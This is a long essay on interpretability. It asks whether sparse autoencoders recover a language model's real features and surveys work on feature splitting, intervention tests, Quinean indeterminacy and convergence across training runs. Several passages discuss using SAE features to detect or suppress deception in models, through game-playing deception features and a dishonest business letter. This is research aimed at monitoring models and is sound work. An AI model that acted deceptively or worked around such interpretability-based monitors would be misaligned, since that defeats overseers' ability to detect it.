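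*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this last criterion because it holds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that Harding's verdicts are less general because each is tied to a particular task. Activations could represent grammatical number when the model chooses a verb but not when it judges a film review. Harding accepts this relativity deliberately, since it lets her avoid the question of how a text-only model's states connect with the world. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about beliefs rather than linguistic properties, keeps criteria similar to information and use but finds misrepresentation redundant for its purposes.

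Use is the most important criterion for choosing between dictionaries. But all the tests start from a property that someone has proposed, and the properties taken from a dictionary can be the wrong ones.

### Giraffes in the data and in the network

A hypothetical network of sixty layers draws animals on request. The first thirty layers reduce the request to about fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The other thirty draw whatever those numbers specify. If someone asks for a giraffe, the word matters only up to layer thirty. After that, the network works from the numbers alone and handles them as it would for any other animal. Setting the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn would produce a picture of one, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

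Interpretability researchers have used this example to argue about what dictionaries find. Suppose we train an SAE on activations from the later layers while people ask for a thousand kinds of animal. A dictionary of attributes needs only fifty features, but most of them are active on every picture, while a dictionary of animals needs a thousand features with one active at a time. Sparsity favours the animals, so the SAE will probably learn "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". None of these features is a variable in this half of the network, and they wouldn't help anyone work out how it draws, even though their labels would be accurate and they would fire on exactly the right pictures.

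The example is slanted because the network does only one thing. A language model can do a huge number of things but does only a few of them on any one input, so its variables may be sparse overall even if many are active within a single task. A dictionary also has a limited number of features. If 16,000 features cover a hundred tasks like this one, each task gets 160, enough for fifty attributes but not for a thousand animals. This reply is weaker for larger dictionaries. With 16 million features, each task would get 160,000, again enough for every animal.

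Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* states the general worry that decomposing one layer's activations without considering the rest of the computation may find features of the activations, which capture their statistics, instead of the features of the model that we wanted.

The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features ...* gives two hypothetical cases of how this could happen. In the first, a language model trains on text that excludes Wikipedia, and researchers then train an SAE on its activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may well learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation style because it helps to compress those activations, although nothing in the model's training would have led it to form a direction for that style. In the second, an SAE for a model that plays strategy games learns a feature that seems to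 track strategic deception. The model actually relies on a broader variable, something like power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those games happen to cluster. Anyone who used the feature to detect deception would miss other deception arising from the same variable.

The post proposes a test in which someone is given five features from a trained SAE and five made-up ones with similar properties, and has to pick out the real ones using the model's weights and at most one prompt, without access to the data set. Guessing would succeed once in 252 tries. In the toy model of superposition the task is easy, because the weights contain the five directions of the pentagon and none of the directions in between. In the drawing network, the weights after layer thirty would show the role of furriness but contain nothing specific to giraffes. The likely result for a language model is less clear.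 Some theoretical work suggests that networks treat the directions of their own features differently from arbitrary ones, for example by correcting small errors in them, and this might leave a detectable trace.

None of this shows that dictionaries do fail. When a commenter said the argument wasn't conclusive, the author agreed and explained that this was why the title *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* uses "may be" instead of "is".

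The case is more awkward if the network uses both sets of features. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a model with a thousand animal features packed into fifty dimensions, where the dimensions correspond to attributes. Some of its circuits act on the animals and others on the attributes, so both sets are network variables. But an elephant's attributes already add up to the whole elephant vector, so a sum that also included "elephant" would be twice as long as it should be. Bushnaq is challenging the assumption that a layer's activations are the sum of all the features the model represents there. If he is right that this can fail, a complete list of a network's variables might not be a dictionary, and an SAE could at best learn part of that list.

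### Several explanations that pass the same tests

The obvious way to find out what a network uses is to change something inside it and see what happens, but one success isn't enough to show that the network uses a particular variable. In the drawing network, adding the "giraffe" direction moves all fifty numbers towards their values for a giraffe, so the picture looks more like a giraffe even though the later layers have no "giraffe" variable.

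Stricter tests check a whole algorithm step by step. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate circuit.

There are many ways to compute XOR. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". Their intermediate steps differ, so a network that used one would have different variables from a network that used the other.

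Méloux and colleagues first took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could implement each intermediate step. They changed a step in the algorithm, made the matching change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. They counted a mapping from steps to neurons as perfect only if the outputs always agreed. After discarding redundant mappings, they found 159 perfect ones, including some for each algorithm.

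They then worked in the other direction, looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85. The neurons in each part could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations. The number is so high partly because the same neuron can be read as different gates, depending on the threshold for counting it as "on". Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold of 0.5 it computes "A or B", and with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "A and B". However, these interpretations only had to be consistent with the activations. The 159 mappings are a bigger problem for the use account, even though there are fewer of them, because each one survived the interventions.

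As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median for the circuit-based method rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as functions were added, up to about four. A language model performs far more tasks, so its computations may be more constrained, but nobody can list all the candidate explanations of what one computes. Méloux and colleagues also studied a network, larger than the logic networks, that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. That result is only weak evidence about larger models because it concerns circuits and not the stricter causal mappings.

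Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that there is a single idealised explanation of a network's behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned. They require a faithful explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, which would exclude one that reaches the right answer through different steps. But they define the match by comparing activations at each layer, and the plain, tilted and merged dictionaries all produce the same activations, so the three are equally faithful by that definition.

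### Readable features and effective ones

If features with clear meanings were usually network variables, raising one would usually change the output in the way its name suggests. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

Their interpretability score came from automated labelling. To test steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. They combined the marks with a harmonic mean so that high marks on two criteria couldn't make up for a very low mark on the third.

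Kendall's τ between the two scores was 0.30. τ is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features.

Many features barely changed the model's next-token predictions when Wang and colleagues amplified them. Average steering scores were between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. When they kept only the features that changed the predictions most, the averages rose to between 0.29 and 0.40. A sparse autoencoder's interpretability had no clear connection with how much its average rose (τ = −0.07).

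Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective features. The last figure may not show this, because they measured the gain as a percentage of the SAE's original score, and an SAE that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain. They also compared whole SAEs, so their results don't establish whether a given readable feature is a network variable, but they do show that a clear label is poor evidence that it is.

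A feature can also affect several concepts besides the intended one. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 383,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The features looked well separated by the usual correlational measures. Most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over ten or more features.

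For each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "science", they chose the feature with the strongest estimated effect on it. They set that feature to five times its highest activity in the training data and used probes on the model's last layer to measure what changed. The intended concept moved as expected, but other concepts moved too. In Gemma, a feature's effect on its own target was typically between a quarter and a third of its combined effect on the values of the other three concepts. There were seven to nine of those values, so on average each moved very roughly 40 or 50% as much as the target. A few features did steer their targets cleanly.

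Oddly, steering with two features at once changed the probes' readings by nearly the sum of the changes each feature caused alone. Mueller and colleagues infer that the features act on separate parts of the activation space, but that this isn't enough to keep their effects separate.

If a feature has to match a human concept, a "science" feature that also makes sentences more positive is a bad one. On the use account it might be correct, because the network might have one variable that affects both topic and sentiment. Probes could distinguish the four concepts in the model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses them separately. The sentences were artificial and the features were pushed very strongly, so some of the interference may not occur in normal operation.

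### What interventions can exclude

Even so, interventions eliminate many candidates. The clearest cases are features that carry information the network never uses. If removing the "Wikipedia citation" feature changes nothing, there is no reason to count it as a network variable, however well it fits its label. The test has to include inputs where the feature could matter, since a feature for verb number will seem unused on sentences where number makes no difference.

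Harding's requirement that other properties stay fixed excludes a different group, the features that seem to work only because editing them disturbs something else, as with the switch from "is" to "was". Changing the input can help too. If frogs strike at cardboard worms as readily as at real ones, the strike doesn't depend on smell or taste. In the XOR networks, a proposed algorithm fails as soon as one intervention gives the wrong output, so the 159 mappings passed a severe test.

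Interventions can't rule out a second description of the same vectors. For instance, raising the child feature in the tilted dictionary is the same edit as raising "short" and lowering "starts with S" in the plain dictionary. The network responds to the vector, so its response fits both descriptions.

Harding's controls don't settle whether the drawing network's features are animals or attributes, because the result depends on which properties the researcher chose to protect. We can't remove "giraffe" without changing at least one of the fifty attributes, which seems to count against treating giraffe as a feature. The same objection applies to furriness, since we can't change it without changing some of the readings for a thousand animals.

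We can learn more from the weights. If each later neuron depends on two or three attributes but on hundreds of animals, the attributes give a much simpler account of how the network draws, and one that also covers unicorns. That is a good reason to prefer the attributes, but it relies on the researcher's preference for simple and general explanations, which doesn't come from the experiments.

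## The view that no decomposition is privileged

If the choice between "giraffe" and "furriness" rests on a preference for simple and general explanations, someone with different aims could reasonably choose differently. The fourth view holds that several dictionaries can describe a network equally well, and that one is better than another only for a particular purpose.

Two different dictionaries can tie exactly on the training loss. Suppose one has a "dog" feature, and the other replaces it with two features that have the same direction, one for dogs in news reports and one for dogs in fiction. As long as the encoder can distinguish the two kinds of text, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, with the same number of active features and the same summed activity. The second dictionary is one feature larger, but the loss doesn't penalise that. So even perfect reconstruction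 at a fixed sparsity doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary. Someone studying how the model writes fiction might want the second dictionary, while someone counting mentions of dogs would prefer the first.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Many interpretability researchers used to assume the opposite, that a network has a definite stock of features and a large enough dictionary would list them all. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity in 2024, called this the strong feature hypothesis. The essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates three claims:

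- **Linearity:** all, or nearly all, of the features a network uses are directions.
- **Interpretability:** each of those directions stands for one thing that a person can understand in isolation.
- **Completeness:** a long enough list of such features would describe the network's whole computation.

Completeness matters for safety, because some researchers have suggested listing all of a model's features and checking that each is safe.

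A feature can be linear without being interpretable. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network could store one along a direction. But a labelling model given the texts that activated the counter might find nothing in common between them, because the count describes the network's own procedure.

Interpretability can also hold without linearity. The days of the week are easy to understand, even though some models arrange them in a circle.

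Completeness is the easiest of the three to lose, because the essay treats it as a consequence of the other two, so it is in doubt if either fails. If most but not all of the network's variables are directions, the list has gaps. If some directions are unintelligible, the list might still be complete, but nobody could use it to check that the model is safe. Even a complete list of variables leaves out how the network computes one from another. For example, we can't tell from an "Arabic" feature whether the network recognises Arabic by its alphabet or its grammar.

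The essay also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something *tacitly*, without any internal item that stands for it. If the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after searching 200 moves ahead, it knows in a sense that the move is better, but its reasons may be spread across the whole search rather than stored anywhere. If a language model pursued a goal tacitly, a dictionary could be accurate about every direction and still have no feature for the goal.

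In a later review posted under *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the author wished the title had said "is wrong" instead. The main argument in the review is a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? This is a good objection to explanations that stop at the feature, but not to those that also describe how later layers use it.

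None of this rules out a right decomposition. If a network has a counter, a description that leaves it out is incomplete. The author also holds, following Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which is close to the use account. But the essay gives one reason to doubt that a feature has a single correct label. In small Pythia models, some features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, but the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole data set suggested something more specific.

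### Levels of description

Williams and colleagues defend the fourth view more directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes progress in the field as "carving neural networks at their joints", but Williams and colleagues question whether there is only one set of joints. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells. Someone studying a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a single event, while someone studying the neuron treats it as a mechanism made of opening and closing ion channels, and neither level is the real one. By the same reasoning, feature splitting need not be a defect, since "dog" and "spaniel" could both be good features at different levels. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network.

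Which decomposition is better can depend on its purpose, as an example from the 2024 essay shows. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination. The nine are sparser, because each picture activates only one of them. They would suit a tester who wanted to check the model on every kind of object. But if the data contained no green triangles, the larger dictionary would have no feature for them, while the smaller one could describe them as "green" plus "triangle". The six are therefore better for predicting what the model will do with new combinations.

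The comparison with biology applies only to descriptions at different levels. Ion channels are parts of neurons, so a description of one is compatible with a description of the other. The plain and merged dictionaries for "starts with S" and "short" are rival descriptions at the same level, so we need a different argument to show that neither is privileged.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

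The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made two easily confused claims that could supply such an argument. The first is the *underdetermination* of theory by evidence. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, an experiment never tests a statement on its own. If a result conflicts with a theory, scientists can keep any part of the theory by changing another, and different changes lead to different theories that fit the same evidence. This limits what we can know, but it doesn't imply that there is no fact about what the world is like.

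The *indeterminacy of translation* does imply that there is no fact of the matter, but only about meaning. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because one is present whenever the other is. To decide between them, the linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the phrase the linguist translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a "yes" would fit both translations. Quine concludes that nothing makes one translation correct and the others wrong.

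Noam Chomsky objected that Quine's indeterminacy of translation is just underdetermination. Evidence in every science fits more than one theory, and nobody concludes from this that trees don't exist. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem, because several translations remain possible even after we adopt one theory of nature and settle every physical fact within it. He also held that every real difference involves a physical difference, so if the physical facts don't settle which translation is right, there is no fact about which one is right.

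The distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy is unusually clear in neural networks, because researchers can read every weight and activation. If two dictionaries agree on all the texts in a sample, the choice between them may only be underdetermined, and more texts or an intervention may settle it. The choice is indeterminate only if knowing everything about the network would still not settle it.

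The change-of-basis identity, in which the changes to directions and activities cancel out, looks like a case of indeterminacy. Quine's argument about reference works the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he reinterprets every name as referring to a different object and every description as applying to the new objects. These two changes cancel out, so every sentence keeps its overall import.

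But the weights of the next layer are physical facts too, and they can favour one dictionary over another. Quine's broader claim, that whole sentences can have conflicting translations, has a similar weakness. A translation has to preserve the links between sentences as well as their links to what speakers observe, and it isn't clear that two conflicting translations could do both. Quine later called this claim a conjecture. To get from the identity to "no fact of the matter", a pluralist about dictionaries has to show that later computation doesn't favour one dictionary either. Several algorithms passed every intervention in Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks, which suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

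### Using features without believing in them

*Constructive empiricism*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1980, takes no position on whether there is a fact about which decomposition is correct. It holds that science aims at theories that are correct about what we can observe, and that we can accept such a theory without believing its claims about unobservable things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to SAEs. A researcher could use dictionary features to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's real internal concepts.

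Joshi and colleagues distinguish an explanation's *instrumental adequacy* (it serves its purpose) from its *ontological faithfulness* (it describes what is really there). If lowering a "deception" feature reliably makes a model more honest, the feature is adequate for that purpose, but the model may still have no variable for deception. They think much interpretability research implicitly claims faithfulness when it has shown only adequacy.

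It is hard to say what counts as unobservable in a network, since every number inside it can be inspected. How many dictionaries are adequate depends on which observations they have to get right. Many will be adequate if the observations are the model's outputs on one set of test prompts, but far fewer will be if they include its outputs on every input and after every possible edit. By that stricter standard, a strict constructive empiricist would reject almost as many dictionaries as a realist would.

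Joshi and colleagues reject a purely pragmatic approach for a related reason. Success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the task that matters, which depends on whether the features capture something the two tasks share. They cite evidence that probes built on SAE features fail when the kind of data changes.

They don't insist on a unique answer, though. They aim to find the *equivalence class*, the set of descriptions that the available evidence can't tell apart, and then ask whether the differences within it matter for the task. They suggest that any invertible linear mixture of the right features will do for sorting inputs into two classes. Steering may require only the subspace that belongs to a concept, however the directions divide it. Editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual features. This is the most precise version of the claim that the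 right decomposition depends on the purpose, and it makes the claim testable.

### Harmless and harmful plurality

A road atlas and a street plan of the same city differ in scale and detail, but both show the river in the same place. If two street plans put a bridge in different places, at least one is wrong, whatever the traveller is using it for.

Quine's discussion of rival theories suggests how to tell these cases apart. Physics in German isn't a rival to physics in English, because each translates into the other. Only theories that can't be translated into each other could threaten realism, and Quine left open whether any such theories fit all possible evidence. Similarly, two dictionaries are harmless alternatives if a rule converts every description and edit in one into the other, and both then predict the same results. The plain and tilted dictionaries meet this condition, since every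 edit in one has an equivalent in the other.

Separate training runs may produce harmless differences of this kind. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 runs and found that the features that varied between runs spanned a highly reproducible subspace. Two runs can be like two choices of axes for the same plane. But by the paper's measure of effective dimension, these subspaces took up 59–65% of the available dimensions, so runs can share a subspace and still differ greatly in their features.

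Suppose the data contain deception only in games. Two dictionaries each have a feature with the same direction, labelled "deception" in one and "bluffing in games" in the other, and the two features fire on the same texts in the data. A researcher then subtracts that direction while the model is drafting a dishonest business letter. The letter should become more honest if the first label is right and stay the same if the second is, so the labels can't both be right. The researcher's purpose doesn't affect which result occurs.

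Whether absorption is harmful depends on what the user knows. In the merged dictionary, a word starts with S if either feature is active. Someone who knows this rule loses no information, but someone who monitors only the feature labelled "starts with S" will miss "short".

### Can a label be false?

A label can be wrong even if no dictionary is privileged. It describes when a feature fires, and often what happens when someone changes the feature, and it can be false on either point. "References to coffee" is a poor description of a feature that fires on "coffin", whatever other dictionaries exist. Quine took a similar view of truth in general. He thought that we always judge truth from within some theory, but that this doesn't make every sentence of the theory true.

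A pluralist can call a feature unhelpful but not wrong. If a feature fires on cats and cars, for example, the label "cat or car" is accurate, but a realist can still object that the network has no such variable. In practice the difference may be small. If the purpose is to predict how the network will behave on new inputs, a feature that matches nothing in the network's computation will probably predict badly, so a pluralist can call it unhelpful.

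### The realist reply

Realists can accept that current dictionaries disagree but deny that this is evidence against a right answer. Joshi and colleagues argue that what we can learn depends on the tests available to us. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet. But one filing was magnetised all along, and a realist would say that features may likewise exist before we have a test that detects them.

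There are good reasons to attribute the ambiguity to the methods. SAEs don't rebuild activations exactly, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations. Better data could also remove some of the ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues describe *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, they provably recover the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. They can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together, but adding texts in which only one changes would fix this.

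Training the same SAEs for longer would not be enough to recover the true dictionary, since Chanin and colleagues found that it had a higher loss than the merged one. Imperfect SAE training also cannot explain the surplus of algorithms found in the XOR networks, because Méloux and colleagues searched the candidates exhaustively without using an SAE.

There may also be a fact of the matter at a higher level than individual features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats SAE features as underdetermined when researchers offer them as mechanisms. It recommends treating the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis, and looking for what stays the same across training runs and models. It cites work in which a model's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried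 it out changed. If this is common, a realist could be right about the algorithm even if a pluralist is right about the features.

The realist reply implies that if there is one true set of features, dictionaries should agree more as methods improve. In a comment on the 2024 essay, its author noted that stronger versions of the linearity claim seem to predict that a sufficiently wide or well-tuned SAE will find that set. The author knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models, and took that as a reason for doubt. That was a little too pessimistic, because Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered four independent features when it had exactly four of its own. Language models are a much harder test, since nobody knows how many features to look for.

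## Whether repeated and larger training runs converge on one set of features

If a network has one true set of features and SAEs can find it, two runs on the same activations should find the same features, and a larger run should keep those features and add more. If many decompositions are equally good, there is no reason to expect either result. Convergence also matters for the coherence account, in which stability is one mark of the best system. It is the first point on which experiments could favour one view over another.

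### Runs that differ only in the seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a value called the *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed.

Because features can come in any order, Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They paired the features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings,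 with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

Paulo and Belrose first compared two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on activations from the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M over 8 billion tokens. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The cosine similarities formed two clusters, so a feature usually had either a close counterpart in the other run or no real counterpart. They call features without a counterpart "orphans".

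The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that each run will always have some features of its own, although nine runs are not many to extrapolate from.

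Many orphans are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well the label predicts where the feature fires. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair because one label scored well and the other badly, so it doesn't show how common interpretable orphans are. On average, features that recurred in more runs had labels that scored higher.

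They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features the model really uses. This is close to the fourth view, but the result doesn't establish it. They trace the disagreement to *local optima*, solutions that no small adjustment can improve. Even if a network had exactly one right dictionary, runs would disagree if training often got stuck before reaching it. Consistent with this explanation, longer training increased the overlap. But more resources don't always bring agreement, since larger dictionaries overlapped less, and so did TopK dictionaries with a larger k.

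### What larger dictionaries add

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes. They used eight for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. By *canonical* they mean unique, complete and atomic; an atomic feature doesn't break down into others.

Their first method, *SAE stitching*, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call the feature *novel*. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by their highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller dictionary, which predicted the result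 fairly well. They used a threshold of 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma).

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of these fires on "make sure", and no feature in the smallest dictionary has a cosine similarity to it much above 0.3. Adding all the novel features to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The remaining features could replace groups of features in the smallest dictionary, usually leaving fewer features active on each input.

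Some of these replacements are ordinary feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. But splitting alone wouldn't produce other features in the larger dictionary, which resembled several features from the smaller one at once, as if "blue" and "square" had combined into "blue square".

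To look for such combinations, they trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It used about four of its 2,304 features to describe each of 49,152 directions. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original feature's description from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

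The novel features show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but a realist would expect that too, since 768 features are too few to cover everything GPT-2 represents. The meta-SAE is a more serious challenge to realism. If sparsity favors one "Einstein" feature over four general ones, larger dictionaries will contain more and more compound features. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The network could also have a separate variable for Einstein even if its direction overlaps with the one for "scientist", because a network might well store related variables along similar directions.

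Leask and colleagues also compared dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. These dictionaries were therefore stable, even though their features weren't atomic by the meta-SAE test. They were trained with a sparsity penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs of this older design agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

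### Attempts to make runs agree

Other researchers treat the disagreement as a defect that better methods could remove. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want every new SAE design to come with a consistency score, alongside its reconstruction error and sparsity. Their score for two dictionaries A and A′ of n features each is

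$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}}\ \sum_{(i,j)} \left|\cos(a_i, a'_j)\right|$$

or the average cosine, ignoring sign, under the best one-to-one pairing. It has no threshold.

Researchers trained seven sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. When features from different runs were paired, the TopK design had a mean cosine of about 0.80 between paired directions, among the highest scores. The researchers chose each design's settings to maximize this score, so 0.80 is closer to what is possible than to what is typical. The mean cosine also ranged from 0.51 among the rarest features to 0.96 among the most common. Better-aligned pairs also had more similar labels. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model rated label similarity at 8.3 for the best-aligned pairs and 1.7 for the worst.

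Song and colleagues found that TopK features agreed better between runs than features from the older design with a sparsity penalty, which conflicts with Paulo and Belrose's ranking. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the older design had many rarely active features that agreed poorly between runs and lowered its average agreement. Neither ranking seems safe to generalise.

Experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, show that runs can disagree for different reasons. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data with 80 true ones. Each run's best matches to the true features had an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs scored only 0.77 with each other because the spare features could differ between runs. Two runs can therefore disagree noticeably even when each has found nearly all the right features. When SAEs had only 80 features for 800 true ones, they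 matched the true features less well (0.75), and the runs agreed even less (0.60).

Instead of looking for better settings, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict what a dictionary can contain. On the image model DINOv2, TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed had an average cosine of about 0.5 after pairing. Fel and colleagues read this as roughly half the concepts surviving a rerun, though an average of 0.5 could equally come from every feature turning by 60 degrees. Their remedy is to require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

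$$D = WA$$

where the rows of A are activations, and each row of W contains weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. A direction can then no longer settle far from the data. A relaxed version allows small departures. They report that this makes SAEs about as stable as classical methods without losing reconstruction accuracy.

But the restriction can exclude the right dictionary. In the example of words that start with S, the activations are (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), and their weighted averages fill the triangle between those points. The merged dictionary's direction for "short", (1,1), is in the triangle, but the plain dictionary's direction, (0,1), is outside it. A strict archetypal SAE could therefore learn the merged dictionary from these data but not the plain one. Repeated runs might all agree on a dictionary that has absorbed "starts with S" into "short".

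Nelson and colleagues based their *identifiable SAE* on the conditions in their uniqueness theorem. Starting from TopK, they let features take negative values, so that one feature can represent a direction and its opposite, and added a penalty for poorly separated directions among features that are active together. In a further version, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. They measured how well two runs agreed on directions by average cosine similarity, and on codes by the share of features active in either run that were active in both.

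| Version | Directions, artificial data | Codes, artificial data | Directions, Pythia-160M | Codes, Pythia-160M | Error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

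On artificial data with randomly drawn directions, the full method recovered almost exactly the same dictionary and codes in every run. On Pythia-160M, it reconstructed activations best, but its results varied most between runs. Most of the gain in consistency on the language model came from allowing negative values, which slightly reduced accuracy. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full method's inconsistency on real activations to difficulties in optimisation. Language model activations may also fit the method's assumptions less well than artificial data do, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

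With 40 features active at a time, an overlap of 0.40 between the codes of two TopK runs means that they typically agree on about 23 of the 40. Two researchers using different runs would therefore read substantially different descriptions of the same token from the feature labels, even when the directions match fairly well.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case for convergence. They assume that a right dictionary exists and work out what SAEs should then find.

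They define an (m, k)-dictionary as m directions of length one, together with codes that are never negative and have at most k active features. The directions must also satisfy

$$\|Bv\|_2 \ge \gamma\,\|v\|_2$$

for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries, where B is the matrix of directions and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property. It rules out duplicates, such as two "dog" features with the same direction, since subtracting one from the other leaves nothing.

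Their single postulate is that some (M, K)-dictionary rebuilds the activations exactly:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) \quad \text{for every text } x.$$

They call its features *atoms*. Their uniqueness theorem also requires the data to be *rich*, meaning that every set of K atoms must occur together, in combinations of strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all.

Suppose a rival dictionary with m directions and at most k active features rebuilds the same activations exactly, so that f(x) = B u(x). The theorem then gives

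$$k \ge K, \qquad m < M \;\Rightarrow\; k \ge 2K, \qquad (m,k) = (M,K) \;\Rightarrow\; (B,u) = (A,z)$$

where the last equality ignores the order of the features. No exact dictionary can manage with fewer active features than the atoms need, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some text. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries with the same K, which could, for instance, contain spare features that never fire.

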